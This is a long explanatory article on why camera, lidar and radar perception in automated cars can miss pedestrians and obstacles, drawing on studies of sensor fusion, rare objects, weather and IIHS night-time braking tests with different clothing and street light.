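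The filter uses only the speed along the line between radar and object, because the Doppler effect doesn't register sideways movement. The pedestrian in the dusk scene is walking almost straight across the car's view, so only about a tenth of their speed, 0.14 metres per second, is towards the car, and the filter would remove them.

If a car and a pedestrian are on a collision course at steady speeds, the bearing between them stays the same until they meet, so the figure stays at 0.14 as the car gets closer. This filter is therefore weakest for crossing pedestrians whom the car is about to hit.

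Imaging radar, also called 4D radar, reduces some of these problems. It uses many more antennas and measures height as well as distance, direction and speed, so it can help tell a stopped car from an overhead sign. Wu and colleagues caution that its points are still sparse and its height measurements limited.

*RadarOSV* (2026), which reconstructs a scene and its motion from radar alone, labelled pedestrians and queuing cars moving at under 2 metres per second as static. Its network processes three frames spanning 0.2 seconds, in which the dusk pedestrian would move 0.28 metres, but even the 86-antenna radar can't resolve less than 0.7 metres at a distance of 30 metres. Few objects in the data crossed the road, so the network also had few examples of crossing to learn from.

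### Combining the sensors

In the dusk scene, the camera may get too little contrast, the lidar may get too weak an echo, and the radar may register a target that seems to stand still. Whether the car detects the pedestrian depends on how it combines these readings. *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between fusing raw data, fusing features (the intermediate patterns that a network computes) and fusing decisions. Engineers often call the first early fusion and the last late fusion.

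In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and software merges the finished lists of objects. This is easy to inspect, but it loses evidence that falls below each detector's threshold. Suppose 5% of similar-looking patches contain a pedestrian, and the camera or the radar alone would raise the probability to 30%. With a threshold of 50%, both detectors report nothing. If their errors are independent, the camera and radar evidence together raise the probability to about 78%. Early fusion can use that combined evidence, but one bad input may affect the whole network.

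Late fusion also needs a rule for when sensors disagree. Suppose each of three sensors independently misses 1% of real objects and reports a nonexistent object in 1% of scenes.

| The car accepts an object if | Real objects missed | Scenes with a false object |
|---|---|---|
| Any sensor reports it | 0.0001% | about 3% |
| At least two report it | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three report it | about 3% | 0.0001% |

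Automatic braking in the Tesla in the Williston crash required camera and radar to agree. A car that braked whenever any single sensor reported an obstacle would stop far too often for things that weren't there. Real systems usually weight each sensor by its confidence and the situation, instead of requiring a fixed number of sensors to agree.

### When all three sensors miss the same object

The 0.0001% in the table, one joint miss per million objects, is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, which holds only if the sensors miss independently. If some shared cause defeats all three sensors in 0.1% of scenes, joint misses occur about once in 1,000 scenes, a thousand times as often. If the shared cause makes each sensor miss only half the time, joint misses are still about 125 times as frequent.

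Tests of one sensor at a time can't reveal this, because each sensor's miss rate is still 1%. A tester has to record all the sensors in the same scenes and count the joint misses. In this example, about 3,000 representative scenes would give a 95% chance of catching at least one joint miss. Confirming a rate of one in a million would take about 3 million scenes.

Heavy spray from a lorry is a plausible cause of several sensors failing together. It blurs the camera's view, causes false lidar points and leaves water on every sensor cover, including the radar's. Slush and road dirt can have similar effects, and Waymo (2026) has built cleaning systems into its sensor set partly for this reason.

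An object's own properties can also make several sensors miss it at once, even when every sensor is working properly and the weather is good. A wooden plank lying across a wet lane at dusk may be only a few pixels high in the camera image, with little contrast, fall between two rows of lidar beams and return almost no radar energy.

Sensors with no shared physical weakness can still fail together because of how their networks were trained. If the camera, lidar and radar networks all learned from the same recorded drives, none of them was trained on an object missing from those drives. Wu and colleagues describe CORENet, a radar network that learns which radar returns to keep by checking them against lidar points. A pedestrian whose coat returned no lidar points would count as noise in that training, so the network could learn to delete a valid radar echo. This is an inference from the method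 rather than a measured result, but a tester could check it with dark clothing.

### Fusion in snow, sleet and fog

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, provide some of the best recent measurements. They used K-Radar, a dataset of camera, lidar and imaging-radar recordings in several kinds of weather, with about 17,500 samples for testing. They sorted its 58 sequences by how much rain, snow or fog blocked the camera's view, and added a camera to two existing lidar-radar detectors. They scored car detection by average precision, comparing predicted and true boxes as seen from above.

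| Detector | Clear view | Partly blocked | Fully blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR with camera | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR with camera and reliability map | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF with camera | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF with camera and reliability map | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

A blocked camera lowered 3D-LRF's score from 38.8 to 25.4, even though the lidar and radar data were unchanged. The remedy was a map that estimates how reliable each part of the image is and reduces the weight of bad parts to as little as 20%. Park and colleagues trained it on images labelled as clear or blocked. When they let the network learn the weights without these labels, L4DR's overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4.

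When the camera's view was fully blocked, detectors that used only lidar and radar also did much worse. This is consistent with a shared cause but doesn't prove one, because the blocked sequences show different roads and traffic. Such scene differences clearly affect the scores, since every detector in the study scored higher in fog than in normal weather, and fog surely doesn't make cars easier to detect. The scores also cover only cars, which are large and mostly metal, so results for pedestrians could differ.

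Lidar still helped in bad weather. Adding it to one camera-radar detector raised the detector's score from 41.5 to 66.4 overall and from 40.4 to 49.1 in heavy snow.

Simulated results need more caution. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) explains that weather in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, mainly affects the camera and doesn't degrade lidar or radar. The researchers added rain and fog effects to the lidar data but left radar unchanged, because there is no validated model of how weather degrades it. Their reason is sensible, but a simulation built this way can't produce a scene in which rain defeats all three sensors.

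### The dispute over camera-only cars

Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo and most other developers of automated cars combine several kinds of sensor. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* recounts Tesla's original case, which was that people drive with their eyes and road builders design signs and signals for eyesight. The company also had an economic argument. In 2019, a Waymo car might have carried over $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, against perhaps $2,000 for Tesla's equipment. Cheaper cars allow a larger fleet, which encounters more rare situations to learn from.

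In August 2025, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, added a safety argument in a post that Teslarati reproduced: "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He claimed that this ambiguity increases risk and that Tesla had turned off its radars to make its cars safer.

Adding a sensor can make a system perform worse. The blocked camera in K-Radar made a detector worse, and the ETH Zurich team that tested the plastic tubes found that adding radar to the lidar on a one-tenth-scale race car slowed its laps from 7.73 to 8.01 seconds. But Park and colleagues removed almost all of the harm from the blocked camera by estimating when the camera was unreliable. Removing a sensor ends the disagreement between sensors without showing which one was right. If the camera misses a pedestrian whom the radar detects, removing the radar also removes that detection.

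Tesla's own history is mixed evidence. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*, drawing on a Washington Post investigation, reports that former employees and others described more crashes and near misses after Tesla removed radar in 2021, though their accounts give no crash rates. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) reports that Musk later conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar plus vision would beat vision alone, but held that no satisfactory radar was available. Imaging radars have since become common, which weakens his objection. The same article reports that NHTSA demanded records on an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us".

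The cost argument against lidar has weakened too. An early Velodyne lidar cost more than $75,000 in 2007, according to Miller. The average price of Seyond's driver-assistance lidars fell from $662 in 2024 to $443 in 2025, according to 刘 (2026) in *激光雷达半年考“交卷*. In *出货飙升之后，激光雷达行业步入大考之年*, 董 (2026) puts the average for Hesai, another Chinese maker, at 1,297 yuan (about $190) in the second quarter of 2026, although that probably includes cheaper units for robots. Chinese passenger cars received more than 1.3 million lidars in the first four months of that year, according to Gasgoo's *LiDAR Growth Accelerates as Non-Automotive Markets Take Off* (2026). Industry experts quoted by 董 worry that the price war may lead suppliers to cut testing. A faulty power chip in one lidar has already led to a recall.

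Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov accepts that cameras are a reasonable choice for matching human drivers or building driver assistance. But he argued in a talk covered by Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026) that when the goal is much safer driving, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". He cited a dust storm in Phoenix where lidar identified a pedestrian the cameras could barely make out. Waymo also told Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with any removed. Waymo has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and Axios notes that Waymo's experience doesn't settle the debate.

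Crash records can't settle it yet either. Carscoops reports that Tesla had covered 380,000 driverless miles by August 2026, a tiny fraction of Waymo's total. If average human drivers have a serious crash about once per 4.7 million miles, as Waymo's benchmark implies, they would have an expected 0.08 serious crashes over Tesla's distance. Tesla could be far better or far worse than that without its record showing it. Its fleet is growing. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Even with more miles, comparing the two companies' crash rates would not isolate the effect of their sensors, because their cars also differ in maps, software and service areas.

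The strongest reason to want independent sensing is that it makes safety easier to prove. Miller writes that Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, is building a robotaxi whose camera subsystem and lidar-radar subsystem can each drive safely alone. If the target is one joint failure per 100 million encounters, two independent subsystems can each fail as often as once per 10,000 encounters. Showing that takes about 30,000 failure-free encounters per subsystem, instead of 300 million for the whole car.

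The saving disappears if the subsystems don't fail independently. A cause that defeats both once per million encounters would make joint failures 100 times as common as the target, and a test of 30,000 encounters would have only a 3% chance of including it. Separate hardware removes some shared causes, such as glare, but doesn't help with an object missing from both networks' training data. Weißenberg (2026) observes in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* that neither camera-only nor multi-sensor cars yet recognise unusual situations reliably.

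## How a trained detector handles an object it has rarely seen

A detector learns what pedestrians look like from its training images, so it may miss one who looks unlike any of those it was trained on, even when the camera image is sharp. For example, it might miss a pedestrian at dusk who is carrying a large sheet of cardboard that hides most of their body.

### From candidate boxes to a list of objects

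*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) describes four steps that most detectors of the time shared. The detector first computes features that describe the edges, textures and parts in each area of the image. It then covers the image with candidate boxes. RetinaNet uses 163,206 boxes for an image of 640 by 480 pixels, while Faster R-CNN keeps only the 1,000 most likely to contain an object. Next, the detector adjusts the edges of each box and scores it against a fixed list of classes plus "background". Finally, when several boxes of the same class overlap heavily, it keeps only the highest-scoring one. Newer designs such as DETR don't need this last step, but they still score boxes against a fixed list.

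Many detectors turn the raw score z for each class into a probability with the softmax function:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Suppose the box around the pedestrian with the cardboard gets raw scores of 2.0 for background, 1.0 for pedestrian, 0.4 for traffic cone and −0.3 for bicycle. These scores give probabilities of 60%, 22%, 12% and 6%. With a threshold of 30%, the detector reports nothing. A threshold of 20% would keep the pedestrian, but also every shadow or poster with a similar score, so the car would brake unnecessarily more often.

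Softmax probabilities always add up to 100% across the detector's classes, which usually don't include one for unknown objects. A box can therefore get a high score even if its contents match no class well. For example, if the raw scores are −3 for truck and −6 each for pedestrian, bicycle and background, the probability for truck is 87%. Some detectors avoid this effect by scoring each class separately, but then an unusual object may fall below the threshold for every class.

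A detector may also misplace the box around an unusual object. Testers usually divide the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover, and count the object as missed if the result is below 0.5. A box that passes this test may still cause the car to misjudge distance, because some single-camera software estimates distance from the bottom edge of the box, where the feet should touch the road. With a camera 1.4 metres up and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the feet of a pedestrian 40 metres away appear 70 pixels below the horizon. If the box stops at the knees, 0.45 metres up, it still scores about 0.74, but its bottom edge is only 47.5 pixels below the horizon, so the software estimates that the pedestrian is 59 metres away.

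Miller and colleagues identified which step failed each time one of two detectors missed an object in the COCO photographs. Faster R-CNN missed 29% of the objects and RetinaNet missed 33%.

| What went wrong | Share of Faster R-CNN's misses | Share of RetinaNet's misses |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate box fitted the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| The adjustment moved a good box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
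| The detector classed every good box as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| The detector gave a good box the wrong class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| The detector removed a good box as a duplicate of a worse one | 7.1% | 6.6% |

In most cases, the detector had a good box around the object but classed its contents as background. But when a person turned familiar objects to odd angles in front of a robot, the main cause of failure was assigning the wrong class. Both detectors are old, so the table is a better guide to how detectors fail than to how often current ones fail.

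### Why a confidence score cannot warn of a missed object

A detector gives a confidence score only to the boxes it outputs. If it outputs no box for a pedestrian, the rest of the system has no score to act on, and the list of detections is the same as it would be if the pedestrian were not there.

Calibration measures only the boxes a detector outputs, so improving it doesn't solve the problem of missed objects. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of its boxes with a score of 0.9 are correct. It could output 1,000 such boxes, 900 of them correct, and miss 500 other objects without any effect on its calibration.

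Many methods for spotting unfamiliar objects examine only the boxes that the detector outputs, so they miss any object that gets no box. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of Faster R-CNN trained on driving images produced no boxes in 59% of the images in one widely used test set of unfamiliar objects. The usual accuracy measures ignored those images. The test set consists of general photographs, so the share could be very different on real streets.

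The detector's internal features may still contain traces of an object that it didn't report. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, trained a second network to read those features and raise an alarm when the detector missed a traffic sign. With the alarm set to catch 80% of missed signs, about 90% of its alarms were correct. Miller and colleagues also found that whenever Faster R-CNN classed an object as background, an earlier stage had already marked the area as likely to contain something. Such alarms are promising, but Rahman and colleagues tested theirs only on signs, which vary much less than pedestrians do.

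### New objects and familiar objects that look different

Schmidt and colleagues call a new kind of object a semantic corner case and a familiar object in unfamiliar conditions a covariate corner case. In their formulas, a semantic case has a rare label, P(*y*) ≈ 0, while a covariate case has a familiar label but few similar images in the training data, P(*x*) ≈ 0. A pedestrian in fog stops being a covariate case once developers add foggy images to that data.

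How a detector fails on a new kind of object depends partly on how much the object differs from those in its training data. Montoya and colleagues found that detectors located unfamiliar objects more often when the objects resembled a known class, as a fox resembles a dog, but also misclassified them as that class more often. The detectors mostly missed objects that resembled nothing in the training data.

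The pedestrian with the cardboard fits neither category neatly, because the label "pedestrian" is common and the street looks normal, but this pedestrian looks unusual. Schmidt and colleagues count unfamiliar versions of known classes as semantic cases, although their formula requires a rare label. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) calls these versions the "intra-class long-tail" and points out that counting labels can't reveal them.

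Hidden legs alone can make a pedestrian hard to detect. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared how often several pedestrian detectors missed people with visible and hidden joints. Hidden hips, knees or ankles raised the miss rate by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the arms and shoulders and 5 for the head. People standing with their legs together were less common in the data than people with their legs apart, and the detectors missed them more often.

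### Texture and surroundings

A detector can rely on features that usually accompany an object, such as its typical surface or background. In *Trapped in texture bias?*, Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave objects in COCO photographs the textures of paintings but kept their outlines intact. The scores of 68 models that find and outline objects fell on average to 47% of their original level. Part of the loss came from the software, because processing the objects without adding a new texture lowered scores to 72% of the original level.

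Researchers disagree about how much image-recognition networks rely on texture. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and found that networks mostly classified the images by texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that people agreed poorly on what the textures in those images showed. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.79 for a redesigned set of images.

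In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time. An older network kept 80% of its accuracy after they smoothed away texture, but only 28% after they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shapes of an object's parts. On the shuffled images, two networks with more modern training kept 62% and 65%, and people kept 76%.

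These results are compatible because smoothing removes a cue, while a new texture adds a misleading one. A network that can recognize an object without texture may still fail when the texture is wrong. Burgert and colleagues also tested only classification, in which the network names the object in a picture but doesn't have to find it.

Industry testers who assessed research methods for the review *From Research to Practice* (2026) reported that the colour of ordinary clothes can make a system miss all or part of a pedestrian, for example when the clothes blend with the background.

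The background can matter even when the contrast is good. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) cut objects out of COCO photographs and placed them in other natural scenes. Across five detectors, missed objects rose by 90% to 227%. With a 227% rise, a detector that originally missed 10 objects in 100 would miss about 33. False detections fell by 33% to 61%, so the detectors mostly reported fewer objects rather than wrong ones. The detector with the largest rise in misses kept 89% of its average precision, so a developer who checks only that score could overlook the problem.

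Turning an object within its original scene nearly doubled the misses, which suggests that a person lying on the road could be hard to detect. The study attributes the misses to detectors forming fewer usable candidates, not to lower confidence in the ones they form.

*Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) found, by contrast, that for many classes a detector seldom used an object's surroundings. Object size may explain part of the difference. When Theodoridis and colleagues restyled only the background, scores for small objects fell to 63% of their original level, while those for large objects hardly changed. Detecting a distant pedestrian may therefore depend more on a familiar background than detecting a near one.

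### Few examples of children and strollers

Training adjusts a network to reduce its total error, so a class with few examples has little influence. In nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, the share of a single class ranges from about 1% to 43% (*CLIP-BEVFormer*, 2024). Detectors handle unlabelled objects even worse, because training counts them as background. For example, each unlabelled plank in the training images trains the detector to ignore planks.

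In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) compared how well detectors recognize common and rare classes of object in the nuScenes dataset. They call a class common if it has more than 50,000 examples and rare if it has fewer than 5,000. In a comparison updated to include detectors from 2026, one called CCF scored 79.8 out of 100 on common classes and 9.2 on rare ones. CenterPoint, an older lidar detector, scored 0.1 on children and 0.1 on strollers. The standard nuScenes benchmark does not show these results because it groups children with adults and leaves out strollers.

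CenterPoint may have labelled many children as adults, so its score of 0.1 doesn't mean that it missed nearly all of them. Ma and colleagues rightly treat mislabelling a child as a smaller error than missing the child. A car should brake for a child or an adult, but it may predict a child's movements badly if it uses a model of how adults move.

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) found systematic failures to detect child pedestrians in simulation, while adult detection was generally robust. Children are smaller than adults and rarer in training data, and the test doesn't separate the two causes. Bright clothing wasn't a reliable solution, since the car braked late for at least one brightly dressed adult.

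### The NIST study of a stop sign

Even a familiar object can become hard to detect when something partly hides it. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied this with a stop sign. They had a car approach the sign at 30 mph in the CARLA simulator and ran five detectors on the car's camera images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR, all trained on COCO.

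The first 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four arrangements of the scene (3⁵ × 4). The sign was fully visible in one arrangement, partly hidden by an ambulance in two, and camouflaged by a fire engine behind it in the fourth. Another 1,056 scenarios added harsher weather and other obstructions, such as trees and graffiti.

The study uses disagreement between the detectors as a substitute for a direct measure of uncertainty. At each distance, it calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the five confidence scores, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. The detectors pass if μ reaches 0.75 before the car comes within 25.55 metres of the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and then stays above that level. If four detectors give 0.9 and one misses the sign, μ is 0.72, just too low to pass, and σ is 0.36. If all five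 miss the sign, σ is zero, so low disagreement is reassuring only when μ is high.

The detectors passed in many scenarios. Among the weather settings, fog and the height of the sun had the largest effects. The lowest sun position in the first set was 10 degrees below the horizon, so "low sun" there means darkness, and we can learn little about glare from the result.

Four cases with the same ambulance partly hiding the sign show how late detection could be.

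| Conditions | μ at 25.55 m | Distance at which μ reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | about 0 | about 13.5 m |
| Heavy rain by day | about 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Heavy rain at night | about 0 | about 12.5 m |
| Cloud, rain and fog at night | about 0 | 11–12 m |

The ambulance alone delayed detection until about 13.5 metres, and the weather and darkness in the last case delayed it by only about 2 metres more. Vassilev and colleagues nevertheless present that case as an example of conditions compounding each other. The four cases can't show how the weather would have affected detection of a fully visible sign.

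Detection generally improved as the car got closer to the sign, but not always steadily. On the rainy night, the detection score μ rose to 0.68 at 16.5 metres, then fell to 0.55 at 13.5 metres before recovering. On a clear day, when the researchers altered the sign's colour, contrast and texture, μ fell to about 0.15 at 31.5 metres, and the detectors mostly gave similarly low scores.

The test is too lenient in rain because the researchers used the dry-road stopping distance throughout. By the study's formula, a car at 30 mph could need about 51 metres to stop on wet asphalt.

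They also made two real drives towards a sign partly hidden by a person. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign at the stopping distance of 19 metres, and μ did not pass 0.75 until about 13 metres. At 10 mph, μ fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres and recovered by 7 metres. These drives show that such failures happen outside a simulator, but two are too few to estimate how often.

The study covered one type of object and used detectors trained on general photographs, so the distances don't apply to a production car. CARLA also simplifies weather and leaves out motion blur. The results identify conditions worth testing, but they don't establish a capability boundary, which separates the conditions in which a detector meets a stated requirement from those in which it doesn't.

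### Detecting unfamiliar images

One remedy is out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data. Schmidt and colleagues compare the average features of each image with those of the training images. Their method separated ordinary street scenes almost perfectly from a dataset of fog, rain, snow and night driving. Light artificial fog was much harder to recognise. When the method was set to catch 95% of images in which fog limited visibility to about 600 metres, it also flagged 84% of clear images. For fog that limited visibility to 150 metres, that figure fell to 7%.

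They suggest that light fog matters less because it has little effect on the models' overall accuracy. But in their test with unusual road obstacles, even the lightest fog made one model worse at separating the obstacles from the road. This model, U3HS, marks the pixels of unfamiliar objects. When set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels, it wrongly marked 26% of other pixels in clear air and 45% in the lightest fog. The fog alarm had a false-alarm rate of 92% in the same test, so it was almost useless for detecting fog this thin. The fog barely affected a second model, Prior2Former, so a tester would have to check each model.

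Methods that examine a detector's boxes find few unknown objects. Montoya and colleagues report that these methods correctly identified about 14% of unknown objects similar to known classes. With the driving-trained detectors, whose test objects were least like the training data, they identified between 3% and 9%. Lowering the detector's threshold would give these methods more boxes to examine but would also produce more false alarms.

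### Detecting obstacles without naming them

A car can also look for anything that occupies space, whatever its class. Occupancy prediction divides the surroundings into small cubes and estimates whether each one is occupied. An overturned trailer then counts as an obstacle even if the detector has no class for it.

The size of the cubes limits the detail such a system can represent. A common research grid uses cubes 40 centimetres wide, so a plank 5 centimetres thick fills only an eighth of a cube's height. Developers often use lidar scans to decide which cubes are full in the training data. If a dark object returned no laser light, the data may mark its position as empty.

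In the Occ3D benchmark (2023), the predictions of the benchmark's own camera model overlapped with the true cubes by about 42% for cars but only 8% for objects outside the named classes. Part of that gap may come from cubes that the model correctly marked as full but labeled wrongly. An occupancy grid also doesn't show whether an object is a concrete block or an empty bag, so the car may brake hard for either.

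### Adding synthetic and rare examples

Developers can fill gaps in the training data with artificial images. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained a detector on images that showed objects outside their usual surroundings. Every version trained this way did better than a version with ordinary training on both altered and original photographs.

Copies don't add much variety, though, because they all show the same object. Ma and colleagues note that pasting rare objects into other lidar scenes helped with moderately rare classes such as bicycles, but helped little with strollers and debris. Vassilev and colleagues warn that synthetic data can worsen performance on real roads. Artificial examples also cover only the objects that someone thought to create.

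Real driving recordings may already contain useful examples that nobody has labelled. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail* searched such recordings for unusual vehicles, and labelling 3% of the remaining data brought large gains on rare vehicles. This method can't find an object that was never recorded.

### Vision-language driving models

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, so they can connect an object with a description even if no driving dataset has a class for it. A detector built this way can search for "person carrying cardboard" without labelled examples from the street. Burgert and colleagues found that models trained this way relied on visual cues most like those people use.

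The benefit for rare objects on the road is partial. FOMO-3D, a 2025 detector that uses large pretrained vision models, scored 54.6 across all nuScenes classes, compared with 47.1 for CCF. Ma and colleagues reached 57.0 by combining the results of separate camera and lidar detectors.

Some newer models also choose the car's path. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 (2025) writes out its reasoning before it plans, and Nvidia reported that its planning accuracy in difficult cases was up to 12% better than that of a version that produced only a path. The written reasoning could help engineers find mistakes, but it may not reflect what determined the path.

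A vision-language model's reasoning is also limited to the information that remains in its image features. Many models divide the picture into patches 14 pixels wide, so an object 4 pixels wide covers less than a third of a patch's width. If the features contain no trace of the object, the model may give a sensible explanation for driving straight at it.

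## How object properties and lighting interact in measured tests

A detector's results in darkness and its results with dark clothing don't tell a tester how it will handle dark clothing in darkness. Somebody has to measure the two together and compare the result with what the separate effects predict. The difference is the interaction:

I = f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither)

Here f is whatever the test measures, such as the number of runs in which a car fails to detect a pedestrian. In an invented example, a car approaches a dummy 100 times in each of four settings.

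| Invented numbers | Lit street | Unlit street |
|---|---|---|
| Pale coat | 2 misses | 8 misses |
| Dark coat | 6 misses | 40 misses |

With neither a dark coat nor an unlit street, the car misses the dummy 2 times. The coat alone adds 4 misses and the unlit street alone adds 6, so the two together would produce 12 misses if their effects added up. The car misses the dummy 40 times with both, so the interaction adds 40 − 12 = 28 misses.

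A tester who changes one condition at a time tries the pale coat on the lit street, the dark coat on the lit street, and the pale coat on the unlit street, but never the dark coat on the unlit street. The three tested settings produce few misses (2, 6 and 8), but the untested one could still have anywhere from 0 to 100. More runs in the tested settings wouldn't narrow that range.

Trying every combination of conditions soon requires a large number of tests. With ten conditions that are each either present or absent, a tester needs 11 settings to change one condition at a time, but 1,024 to try every combination. One compromise is to use covering arrays, which include every pair of conditions in a small number of settings.

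Interactions also take many runs to measure, because the formula combines the random errors of four results. With 100 runs per setting, the invented interaction of 28 percentage points has a margin of error of about 12 points. With 5 runs per setting, the margin is about 55 points, and the tester couldn't tell the interaction from chance.

The sign of the interaction also depends on what f measures. In the earlier example of glare and fog, a pedestrian's contrast was 0.5 in clear conditions, 0.17 with glare, 0.11 with fog and 0.04 with both. If f is contrast, the interaction is about +0.26, so the combination reduces contrast by less than the sum of the separate losses. But the detector needed a contrast of 0.05, so it missed the pedestrian only when glare and fog were combined. If f is 1 when the detector finds the pedestrian and 0 when it doesn't, the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1,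 and the combination is much worse than the separate effects predict.

### Four outfits and three levels of street light

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, has run track tests of how clothing and light affect automatic emergency braking. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested the 2023 models of the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each car drove at 40 km/h toward an adult dummy moving across a crosswalk at night.

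The dummy wore one of four outfits: all black, all white, black with a retroreflective running jacket, or black with retroreflective strips 3 centimetres wide on the limbs and joints. Light towers provided an average of 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crosswalk. Lux measures the light that falls on a surface, and US federal guidance recommends 20 for crosswalks. The dummy came from either the near or the far side of the road. Kidd and Spivey tested all 24 combinations of outfit, light level and side with low beams, then added two tests with high beams, a black outfit and no street light.

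The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of 55 runs and the CX-5 in 88% of 59. The Forester hit it once in 53 runs (2%). IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reduction for each outfit and light level. An average of 100% means the car stopped in time in every run, and anything less means it hit the dummy at least once.

| Car and street light (low beams) | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
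|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

With high beams and a black outfit, the reduction rose from 0% to 40% for the Honda and from 30% to 68% for the Mazda. The Subaru averaged 100% in every setting except strips at 10 lux, where it averaged 82%.

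These averages show how clothing and street light interact. With black clothing and no street light, the Honda's average speed reduction was 0%. Changing only the clothing to white left it at 0%, and adding only 10 lux of street light raised it to 9%. If these effects simply added, both changes together would give 9%. The average reduction with both was 95%, an interaction of +86 percentage points.

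For the Mazda, white clothing alone raised the speed reduction from 30% to 38%, and 20 lux alone raised it to 84%. Adding the two gains predicts a reduction of 92%, or an impact at about 3 km/h. With both changes, the measured reduction was 32%, or an impact at about 27 km/h. That is only 2 points better than with neither change and 60 points below the prediction, an interaction of −60 points.

For the Honda, the same white clothing and 20 lux gave an interaction of +23 points, so an interaction measured on one car can have the opposite sign on another.

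Kidd and Spivey report no evidence that more street light made braking worse. But the Honda's average speed reduction with white clothing fell from 95% at 10 lux to 62% at 20 lux. This drop may be due to chance. Testing of each combination ended after two or three runs, and the averages mix the near and far sides of the road, so each figure in the table probably comes from four to six runs. The 62% average could reflect partial braking in every run or a mixture of full stops and no braking. Kidd and Spivey reported only descriptive statistics, partly because they had just three cars.

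The Subaru's one collision looks worse than IIHS suggests. IIHS writes that the car slowed by more than 80% even in that run, but that figure is probably the average for all runs in that setting. If the Subaru stopped fully in 52 of 53 runs and its overall average speed reduction was 98%, as Kidd and Spivey report, it slowed by no more than about 20% before it hit the dummy.

### Why reflective strips might defeat the braking

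The study's strongest result is for the strips. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the dummy with strips at any light level, probably in about 12 runs each. A car with a one-in-five chance of braking on each run would fail to brake 12 times in a row only about 7% of the time. Both cars often braked for the same dummy in plain black, so adding the strips made them less likely to brake.

Human drivers respond in the opposite way. Reflective strips on the wrists, knees and ankles move in a pattern that drivers quickly recognise as a person walking, which is why road workers and emergency crews wear them.

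The test measured only braking, so it can't show why the cars failed to brake. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have treated the strips on black clothing as separate pieces instead of one human shape. Alternatively, the bright strips may have made the camera shorten its exposure and lose the black cloth between them, much as a bright sign can hide a dark target from a lidar. It is also consistent with the data that the detector found the dummy but gave it a score too low to trigger braking.

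All three cars had forward-facing cameras. The two that failed also had radar, while the Subaru used a pair of cameras and no forward radar. A pair of cameras can measure the distance to an upright object without recognising it as a person, which may have helped the Subaru. But the cars also differ in software, headlamps and braking rules, and a comparison of only three cars can't separate these causes.

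The standard tests may be part of the problem. In the usual IIHS test, the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. Under the institute's older night-time ratings, the CR-V earned "advanced", one step below the Subaru's "superior". Kidd and Spivey warn that strict requirements for test dummies may encourage developers to design for the dummy, and they recommend that testing organisations vary the clothing.

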